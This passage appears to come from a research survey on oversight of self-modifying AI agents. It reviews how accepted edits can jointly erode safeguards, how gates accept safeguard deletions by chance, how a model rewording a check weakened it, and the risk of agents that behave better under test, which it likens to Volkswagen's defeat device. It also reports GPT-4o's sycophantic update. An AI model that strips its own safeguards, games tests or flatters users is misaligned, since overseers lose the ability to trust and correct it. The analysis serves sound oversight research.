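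Their results for GPT-5-Nano show how much comparing with the original can differ from comparing with the previous version. Counting only serious vulnerabilities, 96.2% of single revisions were no worse than the previous version, yet 11.5% of the chains ended worse than the original.

SCAFFOLD-CEGIS protects the code with anchors, which are records of elements that later versions have to keep. It looks for them in three ways:

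- by name, such as functions that validate input, together with functions that stand between user input and a dangerous operation;
- by pattern, such as code that raises an error when permission is missing;
- by general rule, such as the requirement that file-handling code normalise every path.

A revision passes only if the program's tests succeed, a static scanner (a tool that searches code for known vulnerability patterns without running it) finds no additional serious problem, the number of added and deleted lines stays within a limit, and the hard anchors are intact. When a revision fails, the system turns the reason into advice for the next attempt.

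The anchors matter because scanners search for dangerous code and can miss a deletion that leaves none behind. In one case, a user asked the model to simplify a program, and the model removed a function that validated user input. The database queries were still written safely, so the scanner reported nothing. The anchor for that function would have blocked the edit.

To measure such hidden weaknesses, Chen, Bian and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 compare the original and final programs:

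| Protection | Chains with more serious scanner findings | Chains with more hidden weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Scanner | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and scanner | 0% | 12.5% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% |

They suggest that scanning made hidden weaknesses more common because the model treated a clean scan as permission for larger rewrites. If each method covered all 96 chains, the rise is from 12 to 20 chains, which could well be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall from 12 to 2, but with that method the model completed only 77% of the requested revisions instead of all of them. The programs averaged 124 lines, and one language model judged which had hidden weaknesses, so the percentages may not carry over to large systems. Prompts and memories would be harder to anchor than code, for the same reason that they are harder to analyse.

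The anchors are also only partly fixed. The system searches for them again in the current code at the start of each round, so an element that disappears unnoticed is absent from the next list. Medium-priority anchors expire after ten rounds and low-priority anchors after five, unless the element is still present. If revisions repeatedly break an anchor and the system eventually accepts one of them, it can lower the anchor's priority or turn a hard anchor into a warning. This lets the code evolve, but it also amounts to approving a new baseline without a full review. A stricter version would take the anchors from the approved baseline and let only a reviewer remove them.

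### How regulated fields treat cumulative change

Medical device makers faced this problem long before AI agents did. In the United States, many devices reach the market through a 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. The manufacturer can then make small changes without a new submission. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device* (US Food and Drug Administration, 2017) tells manufacturers to compare each changed device with the version last cleared and consider the cumulative effect of all changes since then. Ten minor changes can therefore require a new submission even if none would alone.

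This closely resembles comparing an agent with its approved baseline, and it has a similar weakness. The device used as the standard for a new clearance may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older one. Over several generations, a device can end up very different from anything regulators examined from first principles, a problem critics call predicate creep. The analogy is weaker on practical matters. A manufacturer's engineers choose each change and can explain it, while an agent may submit several proposals a day, and a change of model can alter the effect of components nobody edited.

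The FDA also lets makers of AI-enabled devices get planned changes authorised in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how they will be tested and their expected effects, including their combined effect. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guidance on these plans is final, while broader guidance on managing such devices over their lifetime is still a draft. A team could write a similar plan for an agent, listing the components it may edit and the tests that each edit must pass. This plan would be less informative than one for a device because the edits themselves are not known in advance.

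Engineers also have little research to draw on. Mirto and colleagues classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and related systems and found that only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system remains valid over time, compared with 105 on behaviour in general. The counts don't reflect the quality of the research.

Aviation regulators compare a changed aircraft with current rules as well as with the earlier design. Under the US changed-product rule, a manufacturer that alters a certified aircraft must generally meet the latest safety requirements, with exceptions such as for changes that are not significant. Regulators first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX fifty years later as a further change to the same type. Two MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, an automatic flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose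 down in response to a faulty sensor.

In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined the certification. It found that the documents submitted to the regulator contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It recommended that regulators evaluate every change for its effect on the whole aircraft and set criteria for when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements.

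The 737 MAX case supports reviewing an agent's whole configuration when approving a new baseline, and judging it by current standards, because a configuration that matches an old original can keep the original's weaknesses. But the crashes are weak evidence about small accidental changes that add up, because engineers designed MCAS deliberately and its certification failed partly through poor communication about how it worked. Aviation also has detailed safety requirements built up over decades, while a team reviewing an agent often has to write its own.

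The EU's AI Act uses the initial assessment as the reference point for later changes. It defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027 or August 2028.

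The definition refers to "a change" and gives no method for adding up many small ones. Nannini and colleagues identify the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification as a particular difficulty for agents. They report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or on behaviour that changes during use. A provider could document the acceptance gate, the limits on what the agent may edit and the triggers for a full comparison, but it is unclear whether a regulator would accept this as a description of changes the agent has not yet proposed.

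## How often accepted changes do harm together

Cumulative review is worth the effort if accepted changes often do harm in combination, because damage will then build up even if each proposal passes an excellent check on its own. If such harm almost never occurs, a team can judge each proposal separately and focus on improving that check.

How rare is rare enough depends on the number of changes. Suppose that a share p of all pairs of accepted changes does harm together and that the gate misses it. After n changes, the expected number of harmful pairs is

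p · n(n − 1)/2.

If one pair of changes in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.1%), the expected number of harmful pairs is 0.05 among ten changes and 2.4 among seventy. A new configuration with few changes would therefore rarely contain a harmful pair, but an old one with many changes probably would.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured p most directly. They found 43 pairwise and 18 three-way failures, which made up between 0.5% and 18% of eligible tests, depending on the benchmark. Those rates depend on which updates and tasks the researchers chose, so agents that build up changes while they work give better evidence of how often such failures arise in practice.

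### What one gate rejected

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write rules for themselves in plain language, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action". A gate determines which rules persist. The agent cannot edit the gate, the evaluator, the stored test cases or the record of past decisions.

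The evaluator scores the agent's progress after every turn. It raises an alert if the agent goes ten steps without a meaningful gain and has never scored 0.5, or if its score falls more than 0.15 below its best. If a closer check of the latest step confirms a fault, the system stores the session as a test case. The agent can then read the alert, look at what went wrong and propose a rule, which applies provisionally while the gate tests it.

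The gate replays up to three stored failures of the kind that prompted the rule. It also replays up to two protected cases, which are sessions where the agent scored well on at least one measure. Let Δ_j(s) be the change in score j on session s. The gate accepts the rule if

Δ_target(s) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failure s, and

Δ_j(s) > −0.05 for every replayed session s and every score j.

A large gain on the target cannot make up for a loss elsewhere.

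When replay is impossible or inconclusive, the gate checks the next three sessions. It accepts the rule if the failure stops or becomes less frequent by at least five percentage points. If there are no earlier sessions, it sets the earlier failure rate at 100%, so the rule passes if even one of the three sessions avoids the failure. If the failure actually occurs at random in 70% of sessions, a useless rule passes about two times in three. This fallback test also has no protected cases. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was unavailable, the gate accepted all 70 proposed rules.

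The researchers compared agents with and without this system in 16 matched pairs of runs, using four models and four sets of tasks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the gate accepted 1,244 and rejected 1,062. Replay settled 803 of these decisions:

| Result of replay | Rules |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 420 |
| Rejected: fixed its target but damaged a protected case | 211 |
| Rejected: did not improve its target | 172 |

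The 211 harmful fixes are 55% of the replay-based rejections and 26% of all replay-based decisions. A gate that checked only whether a rule fixed its target would have accepted all of them. In one case, the score for completing the task fell by 0.60.

This result supports careful review of single changes, because it mainly concerns single rules and a gate that checked them one at a time caught them. Some of the 211 may still be interaction failures, because the gate tested each new rule together with all the rules already active. Tayebati and colleagues did not also test each new rule by itself, so their results don't show whether the damage came from the rule alone or from its interaction with other rules.

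The true number of harmful fixes could be higher or lower than 211. The gate replayed at most two protected cases, which were not chosen for their relevance to the rule, so it must have missed some damage. But an agent's scores vary by chance, and nobody measured how often a second replay would have led to the same verdict. With four scores in each of five sessions, a rule has 20 chances to show a drop of 0.05. If each score had a 2% chance of dropping that far by chance alone, the gate would reject a harmless rule about a third of the time.

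In all 16 pairs, agents with the system met more of their tasks' requirements on average, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. The larger of these two experiments used GPT-5.6 Terra on AppWorld, a set of long tasks involving everyday apps, where the average score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The researchers didn't test a version that accepted every rule immediately, so writing rules could account for the gains even without a gate.

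### A decline after every rule had passed

For five of the 16 pairs, Tayebati and colleagues also tracked how the advantage of the agent with rules changed over the run. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, it disappeared:

| Quarter of the run | Advantage over the agent without rules |
|---|---|
| First | +0.017 |
| Second | +0.009 |
| Third | +0.006 |
| Fourth | −0.016 |

The average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the run to 70 in the last. The text the model read per turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the agent without rules. Both agents did the same tasks in the same order, so harder tasks late in the run do not explain the decline.

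Each rule had passed the gate, so the researchers conclude that the harm came from the collection of rules. They suggest that the growing text may have drawn the model's attention away from what mattered, or that some rules may have conflicted, but they cannot tell which from their data. A third possibility is that a few rules were harmful on their own and got past a gate that checked only two protected cases.

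An experiment could distinguish between dilution, conflicts between rules, and mistakes by the gate. A team could rerun the last quarter's tasks many times, each time with a different random half of the rules. If performance depended only on how much text remained, the problem would be dilution, and a cap on the number of rules would help. If performance fell only when two particular rules were both present, those rules would conflict. If a single rule lowered the score whenever it was present, the gate would have been wrong to accept it.

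The other tracked runs give little sign that decline is normal. With GPT-5.6 Terra on AppWorld, the advantage stayed positive in every quarter while the number of rules grew from 10 to 47. Two customer-service runs improved as rules accumulated. A Terminal-Bench run with only ten tasks got worse, but it had about seven rules throughout, so accumulation was not the cause.

The trend in the Luna run has a p-value of 0.022. If five independent runs had no real trend, the chance that at least one would show a result this strong is about 10%. The researchers also used only one random seed, which matters because an agent's early rules affect which failures it later meets and which rules it then writes. The decline is a plausible case of harmful accumulation, but a few repeat runs would considerably strengthen or weaken that interpretation.

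### Why the corpus guard missed the decline

The system has a second check for this kind of problem, the corpus guard. It replays every stored case under the full set of active rules and fails the set if any score on any case has dropped by at least 0.05. This is a limited form of cumulative review. Tayebati and colleagues give three reasons why it could not have registered the decline in the Luna run:

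- The guard replays only sessions that the system stored after a confirmed fault, whereas the decline appeared across the whole run of tasks.
- It looks for a drop of 0.05 on a single case, and the decline was a smaller average loss spread over many tasks.
- If the cause was the growing number of rules, replaying an old case may not recreate it.

The third reason is that the rules the agent reads depend on the state of its search at the time, which a replay may not reproduce. The agent's context normally holds only a directory of rule files, and it looks up their contents when it needs them. A search within a file shows the eight accepted rules that match best.

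A team could fix the first two problems by storing a random sample of ordinary sessions and testing the average change in score as well as each case. The results of the Luna run suggest that the difference in task scores between two versions has a standard deviation of about 0.1. At that level, the team would need about 70 tasks, each run four times under each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 0.033, the size of the decline from the first quarter to the last.

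All the scores in this study measure task performance, so the gate and even an improved guard would pass a rule that made the agent less safe but equally effective. The researchers also assume that the agent isn't trying to get around the system, and they tested only written rules. Oversight raised total costs by 72% and made runs 1.7 to 7 times as long, mostly because the agent waits for the evaluator after every turn.

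### Combinations that help and edits that overwrite

Changes can also do more good together than apart. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) measures the interaction between two parts of a revision, A and B, as

I = (S_AB − S_0) − [(S_A − S_0) + (S_B − S_0)],

where S_0 is the original agent's score and the other terms are the scores with A, with B and with both. A negative value means that the parts achieve less together than their separate gains would suggest, which need not make the combination harmful.

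In six of eight revisions, the agent was more reliable with the complete revision than with either part alone. One coding agent scored 69.9 originally, 69.1 with the first part and 68.0 with the second, but 72.6 with both. The formula gives I = 2.7 − (−0.8 − 1.9) = +5.4. A reviewer who tested the parts separately would have rejected both and missed the improvement. But these eight revisions had all been accepted whole, so good combinations are probably more common among them than among proposals in general.

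Later edits can also undo earlier gains. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 tasks of one kind, then 50 of another, while they kept updating a single configuration. In one sequence, the first kind of task required the agent to ask users for missing details. The second kind supplied every detail and penalised needless questions. During practice on the first kind, the optimiser GEPA raised the agent's score on those tasks by 15.5 percentage points. After practice on the second kind, only 2.5 points of that gain remained.

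Meta-Harness, another method in the study, accepts an edit only if it raises accuracy on validation tasks of the current kind. In three sequences with eight task groups in all, its final configuration did worse than the original on four groups. The losses were 2.0 to 3.5 points, which could be chance with 400 test runs per configuration. Averaged over all four sequences, all three methods improved on the original, Meta-Harness by 1.4 points and GEPA by 3.7.

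A gate that also retested old tasks could have caught GEPA's 13-point loss as it happened. The result therefore supports keeping old tests in the gate as much as it supports reviewing changes together.

### Reports from deployed systems

The best-known deployed case involves training changes rather than configuration edits. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days after completing the release, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

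OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined candidate improvements involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which "had looked beneficial individually". One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one by one, so a single change may have caused most of the harm.

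Reviewers did examine the combined model before its release. It did well in offline evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the good results. Reviewing the changes together was not enough because no release test measured sycophancy, which had got worse.

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced complaints about its coding agent to three changes it had released separately in March and April 2026:

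- a lower default for how much the model reasons before it answers;
- an efficiency measure whose faulty code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning;
- an instruction in the system prompt to keep replies short.

The first two changes did harm by themselves. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that only the third hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects, using a broader set of tests, and one test showed a drop of 3%. The published evidence does not prove an interaction, because removing a line from a full prompt shows its effect alongside the other lines but not whether it would be harmless alone.

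The changes also made one another harder to find. They affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning hid the deletion bug in most command-line sessions. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. When Anthropic later had AI models review the code with all the relevant repositories available, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

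An earlier incident shows more clearly how one change can magnify another. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing fault on 5 August sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine adjustment to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased the share of misdirected requests, and on 31 August that share reached 16% in the worst hour. A reviewer who considered the second change alone would have had little reason to object, though this isn't quite an interaction failure because the first change was already faulty.

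The same postmortem describes an interaction between a repair and an old workaround. In December 2024, engineers had added code to stop the system from occasionally dropping the most likely next word. In August 2025, they fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a different bug that the workaround had been hiding without anyone knowing, and the system sometimes chose the wrong words.

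By contrast, when OpenAI investigated users' complaints about its Codex coding agent, it tested two months of prompt changes and concluded that they had not caused a regression (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). The team found no single large cause and instead blamed a combination of gradual shifts in behaviour and several smaller faults. Engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off. Sixty independent flags allow about 10¹⁸ combinations, far more than anyone could test.

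*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code on the same 50 tasks with the same model. The number of tasks solved did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as much text and nearly twice as many tool calls. Every change to which the researchers traced a regression had passed the project's automated checks. A series of accepted releases can therefore increase an agent's use of text and tool calls without measurable benefit, but the study doesn't establish how much of the increase came from changes interacting.

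### Why the rate is still unknown

The company reports are not enough to calculate a rate, because nobody has published how many combinations of changes the companies released without trouble. Companies also tend to write these reports after many users complain, so the reports leave out both uneventful releases and failures that users never noticed. They could therefore make harm seem more or less common than it is.

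They show that harmful combinations can get past experienced teams with several layers of testing. Together with the failures that Zhang, Liu and colleagues produced from ordinary updates, this is enough to reject the claim that interaction failures are too rare to matter. It doesn't establish that most agents with dozens of accepted changes contain a harmful combination. The results from the Self-Healing Harness and Meta-Harness suggest that accumulated changes usually help on average, with losses in some places.

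A team can estimate its own rate by counting how many full reviews find a fault that the tests of single changes missed, but it needs many reviews to be confident in the estimate. If 20 independent reviews find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 14% per review at the 95% confidence level, and the reviews may also have missed some faults.

These cases are even less useful for judging how common environment-sensing logic is. Users noticed the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic because the systems got worse in live use. In the staging example, the agent's live behaviour never changes, so users have nothing new to complain about. A gate like that of Tayebati and colleagues could count the profile edit as a successful repair, and the corpus guard would find no regression. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that such logic is rare.

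The rates for other interaction failures don't apply here either. Environment-sensing logic might be less common than an ordinary clash between two rules because it needs three parts that fit together, although the hyperagents wrote similar parts without being asked.

The deployed cases closest to an agent behaving better under test involve differences between internal and public versions of the same product. An experiment that ran only on Anthropic's internal servers made the Claude Code deletion bug harder to reproduce, and the company now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version. OpenAI moved its employees to the same Codex setup as its customers for a similar reason. People created these differences for ordinary engineering purposes, and neither company reports an agent whose accepted changes made it behave better under test. None of the studies here checked for such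 an agent by running the same accumulated configuration with and without signs of testing.

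## What a check of the current configuration can miss

Reviewers test a configuration with a particular model and all its safeguards working, in an environment they control. Good results may not hold if someone replaces the model, a safeguard fails, or the agent behaves differently outside the test.

### Safeguards that cover for one another

If two safeguards prevent the same harm, tests of the current configuration don't reveal that one has been deleted. So and colleagues call such a deletion "masked" and the gradual loss of safeguards through these deletions "masked erosion."

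They studied it in two environments. The AppWorld agent, whose notes contain login credentials, has four safeguards against misusing other people's accounts:

- the owner label states which user each note belongs to;
- the credential check lets the agent use a noted credential only if it matches the requester's own;
- the account check makes the agent confirm after login that the account is the requester's;
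- the caution rule forbids using other people's credentials or acting on their accounts.

In OpsSim, a simulated operations service, the agent clears out old cache and lock entries, and does harm if it deletes one that is still in use. The safeguards are instructions to stay within the scope of the request, ask the owner before deleting, use administrator rights only when necessary, and do a trial run before deleting by pattern.

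Four safeguards have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, from none of them to all four. The researchers ran the agent under every subset on tasks that contained a trap, such as a note with somebody else's password. They called a subset T protected if its harm rate h(T) was at most 5%. The margin is the smallest number of deletions that leads to an unprotected subset:

m(T) = min { |T \ T′| : T′ ⊆ T and h(T′) > 5% }.

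These are some of the AppWorld results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model in the study:

| Safeguards in force | Harm rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 2 |
| Owner label and credential check | 0% | 2 |
| Credential check | 0.8% | 1 |
| Account check and caution rule | 5.8% | 0 |
| Caution rule | 16.7% | 0 |
| None | 69.2% | 0 |

The first three configurations look almost equally safe, but a single deletion could raise the third's harm rate to 69%. The full set has a margin of 2 because removing both the owner label and the credential check leaves the agent unprotected. That result is close to the limit and depends partly on how the researchers counted harm. They counted the account check itself as misuse when the agent had logged in to the wrong account. If they hadn't, the account check would be enough on its own and the full set would have a margin of 3.

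### Deletions accepted by chance

So and colleagues then ran 411 self-improvement loops under ten acceptance rules. In 393 of them, the proposed change in each round was to delete one randomly chosen safeguard, and the researchers recorded whether the gate accepted it. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the configuration freely. Most loops lasted eight rounds, and in most of them the gate compared the parent and the candidate on 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap.

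In AppWorld, deleting a safeguard made little difference to how many ordinary tasks the agent solved. A greedy gate, which accepts any candidate that solves more tasks than its parent, still accepted 48% of the proposed deletions. A gate that required a statistically significant gain on the same tasks accepted 4%. Five of the six loops with the greedy gate ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguards left, while none of the six loops with the significance test did.

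Chance explains most of the greedy gate's acceptances. It accepted 63% of masked deletions, but it would have accepted about 36% of edits that changed nothing. The final configurations from the greedy loops solved 36% of ordinary tasks on average, compared with 40% for the original, so the agent lost its safeguards without becoming more useful.

The test batches did not reveal this in advance. Three gates that checked only task success accepted 32 deletions after which the agent was still protected. The batches for those decisions included 114 trap tasks, and the new version never did harm on a trap task where its parent had not.

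The significance test also rejects most small improvements. It would accept an edit with a real gain of 7.5 percentage points in only 8% of decisions, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. Its rare mistakes also accumulate over many rounds. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, the chance of an unprotected configuration would reach 19% after 64 rounds and 77% after 200.

### Why larger batches can remove more safeguards

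A significance test gives much less protection when a safeguard makes the agent worse at its job. In one version of OpsSim, the agent had only three steps per task, and following the safeguards used some of them. DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all the safeguards and 100% with none. So deleting safeguards was a real improvement by the gate's standard, and four of six loops with the significance test ended unprotected.

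To control this cost, the researchers allowed a fourth step, which made the safeguards free, and then had the owner fail to reply on a chosen share of tasks. Asking the owner first now cost the agent those tasks. With 40 tasks per batch, the significance test gave these results:

| Ordinary tasks lost to the safeguards | Loops that became unprotected |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 6 |
| 3% | 0 of 6 |
| 8% | 1 of 6 |
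| 15% | 6 of 6 |
| 32% | 4 of 6 |

At a cost of 15%, batches of 40 tasks led to the loss of all six configurations, while batches of 20 kept all six protected. This may be surprising, since more data usually lead to better decisions.

Like PACE, the gate ignores ties. A candidate that is no better than the current configuration has a 2^(−w) probability of winning all w remaining tasks. That probability is 6.3% for four wins and 3.1% for five, so a candidate with no losses needs five wins to pass at the 5% level.

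Suppose that deleting a safeguard lets the agent solve an extra share c of tasks and never makes it fail one. The number of wins in a batch of n independent tasks then follows a binomial distribution, and the gate accepts the deletion with probability

P(Binomial(n, c) ≥ 5).

| Tasks per batch | Safeguard costs 3% of tasks | Safeguard costs 15% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | less than 0.1% | 17% |
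| 40 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 120 | 29% | almost 100% |

A larger batch shows more accurately whether deleting a safeguard raises task success. But the calculation leaves out the value of what the safeguard prevents, so a more accurate gate is better at removing safeguards that reduce task success. Small batches are a poor remedy, because the gate would also miss useful improvements.

The experiment supports this explanation more strongly than any exact threshold. A simulation that So and colleagues finalized before the runs predicted that about two of the six loops with 20-task batches would fail, so the perfect result was partly luck. With 120-task batches, five of six loops failed even at a cost of 3%. But the tasks in those batches were drawn repeatedly from a small pool, and repeats were counted as separate evidence. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances in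 the 120-task loops.

### What a harm audit can and cannot prevent

A gate can also reject candidates that do new harm on trap tasks. For a masked deletion, the candidate's harm rate is at most 5%, so an audit of k independent trap tasks detects new harm with probability at most

1 − 0.95^k.

For the four trap tasks in a typical batch, this chance is 19%. The actual rate of new harm after masked deletions was 1.6%, which lowers the chance to about 6%. When a deletion left the agent unprotected, new harm appeared on 42% of trap tasks. A gate that audited every trap task in its batch found new harm after 14 of 18 such deletions, but after only 2 of 29 masked ones.

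A much larger audit prevented every loop from ending unprotected, but it didn't preserve the margin. Each row below covers six AppWorld loops:

| Gate | Trap runs used for checking | Unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse under Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | none | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy with small audit | about 4 per batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy with large audit | 120 per version | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
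| Greedy with one-safeguard removals | 30 per safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Significance test | none | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Five of the six configurations from the large audit ended with a margin of 1. Even a perfect audit would miss this thin margin, because a candidate with one sufficient safeguard is safe under the current model. Its margin depends on what would happen after another deletion, and the audit doesn't run the configuration with that deletion.

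The large audit worked well when safeguards didn't overlap. The researchers built a version of OpsSim with four kinds of trap and exactly one safeguard against each, so every deletion caused detectable harm. The audit rejected all 23 deletions that the greedy rule would have accepted, and every loop kept all its safeguards.

The last column of the table shows why the margin matters. Because some of the greedy configurations were already unsafe under DeepSeek, So and colleagues also compared only those that were still protected. Under the weaker Qwen3-30B, configurations from gates without a significance test misused credentials in 30% of runs, compared with 0.4% for those from the significance test.

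For DeepSeek, either the owner label or the credential check was enough to prevent misuse, but Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the owner label. Misuse occurred in 2 of 200 runs when the final configuration had the label and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 runs with the label alone, and in 89 of 200 runs without the label.

The margin is only a rough guide to how a configuration will behave under another model. Under DeepSeek, a configuration with only the owner label and one with only the credential check both had a margin of 1, but Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 23% of runs with only the label and 58% with only the check. However, Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few teams would choose it for this job. With two stronger replacement models, the gap between the gates shrank from about 30 percentage points to 2.5.

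### Two ways to keep the margin

A reviewer can run an ablation, testing a configuration with each safeguard removed in turn. If the agent stays protected every time, the margin is at least 2. In AppWorld, a greedy gate with this check kept all six loops protected, and its final configurations solved about as many tasks as those from the greedy gate alone.

The check can be wrong because it relies on samples. The gate ran 30 trap tasks per removal and allowed at most one case of harm, so a version with a true harm rate of 10% would pass 18% of the time. Four of the six final configurations had a margin of only 1, although the rule's target is 2.

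A larger margin requires more test runs. To ensure a margin of 3, a reviewer must test every pair of removals as well as every single removal. With 20 safeguards and 30 runs per test, single removals take 600 runs and pairs take another 5,700.

The check also tests whether each safeguard is still needed, but this can miss changes to a safeguard's wording. When a language model rewrote the configuration freely, it rarely deleted a safeguard. In one proposal, it changed the account check to apply only when the agent was unsure who owned a note. With no other safeguard in force, this version led to misuse in 63% of runs, compared with 38% for the original wording. The ablation gate let the credential check become weaker in all three loops with free rewriting.

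The other approach is to freeze the text of the safeguards, which also preserved safety in the AppWorld runs with free rewriting. Freezing doesn't need to cover everything. In the three-step version of OpsSim, the researchers froze only the rule about asking the owner, which was enough to protect DeepSeek by itself, and let the gate delete the rest:

| Gate in three-step OpsSim | Unprotected loops | Ordinary tasks solved at the end |
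|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 100% |
| Significance test | 4 of 6 | 100% |
| Greedy, with the owner rule frozen | 0 of 6 | 95% |
| Greedy, with one-safeguard removals | 0 of 6 | 65% |

Freezing one rule hindered the work much less here than using the ablation gate, which had to keep three safeguards that made the work harder. But a team has to know which rule to freeze, and the agent then depends on that rule. A team that expects to change models would probably do better to accept some redundancy.

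Another model, used as a judge to flag edits that weaken safeguards, had mixed results. In the loops with free rewriting, it would have stopped all seven edits that relaxed a safety check and passed the gates. With GEPA, the automatic optimiser, it flagged 17 rewrites of the credential rules, but the researchers confirmed only two as relaxations, and GEPA had kept neither. The judge missed the changes to the note template that led to misuse under Qwen3-30B.

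### How far these results reach

The study by So and colleagues tests how gates respond to proposed deletions, so it doesn't estimate how often real optimisers propose them. It covers two environments, each with one kind of harm and four safeguards. In other tests, strong models avoided most of the harm even without written safeguards. Masked erosion matters most when the model wouldn't avoid the harm by itself, several safeguards each prevent it, and a later change makes the lost ones necessary.

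The researchers registered 177 predictions before the relevant runs. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part, and six could not be scored. Seven of the 14 tests behind the main claims held. Among the other seven, three results went in the predicted direction but fell short, two effects were stronger than expected, and two gates that checked for harm performed worse than expected.

The researchers expected a small audit to be enough when safeguards didn't overlap, but five of six loops ended unprotected. Each safeguard blocked only one kind of trap, and a batch with about four trap tasks often contained none of the kind that a given safeguard blocked. A small audit can therefore miss the loss of a safeguard even when no other safeguard blocks the same traps.

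The researchers also came late to the explanation that gates accept AppWorld deletions by chance. They first predicted that these deletions would really improve task success, but that effect didn't appear in a second sample. They fixed their main predictions about batch size before running those loops, so that part of the study is more convincing.

### Volkswagen's emission software

A configuration can also keep all its safeguards but use them only during tests. The best-documented example in software is Volkswagen's diesel cars sold in the United States. The company admitted to a detailed statement of facts about them in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* (2017). Its engineers acted deliberately, unlike anyone in the staging example, but the case shows what reviewers could and couldn't detect from outside.

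US regulators measured a car's emissions as it followed a published schedule of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run at speed without moving. From 2006, Volkswagen engineers developed software that recognised these tests. When it detected one, the car met the limits for nitrogen oxides. On the road, the software made the emission controls much less effective, and emissions were sometimes 35 times the permitted level.

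In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars. The engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put extra strain on the exhaust system. They decided to make the software's test recognition more precise by also using the angle of the steering wheel. Some employees raised concerns, but a senior supervisor authorised the change in April 2013. Volkswagen put it into new cars and later added it to existing ones through software updates during maintenance.

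Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the 2014 update would improve the cars. The company did want the update to prevent further failures, but its description left out the change to how the cars recognised tests. Running the official test before and after the update would not have exposed the change, because the cars were designed to pass both times. Comparing the update with the version first approved would not have exposed it either, because that version already recognised tests.

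Road measurements revealed the difference. In March 2014, Volkswagen employees learned of a West Virginia University study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, in which two of the three cars had emitted up to about 40 times the permitted level on the road. Regulators ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions, while Volkswagen offered false explanations and supposed repairs. In August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told regulators that some cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer. Two weeks later, Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device, the legal term for such software.

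The road study showed the difference in behaviour about 17 months before regulators learned its cause. About 585,000 cars had the software. According to the Department of Justice, the court accepted the plea agreement in April 2017 and ordered Volkswagen to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

Regulators had already required much of the information they needed. Manufacturers had to list and justify every design element that sensed conditions such as temperature or speed and adjusted the emission controls. The law also defined a defeat device mainly by its effect in normal driving, so regulators didn't have to show what its designers intended. A team reviewing agents could adopt both ideas by requiring each proposal to list the environment signals it uses and by judging the proposal by its effects in live use. Volkswagen left the software out of its applications, so a team also needs a way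 to check these lists.

### Finding the logic in the firmware

The engine software itself offers such a check. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), analysed firmware, the complete software image installed in an engine's control unit. They couldn't easily run these images on an ordinary computer, so they built a tool called CurveDiff that examines the code without running it:

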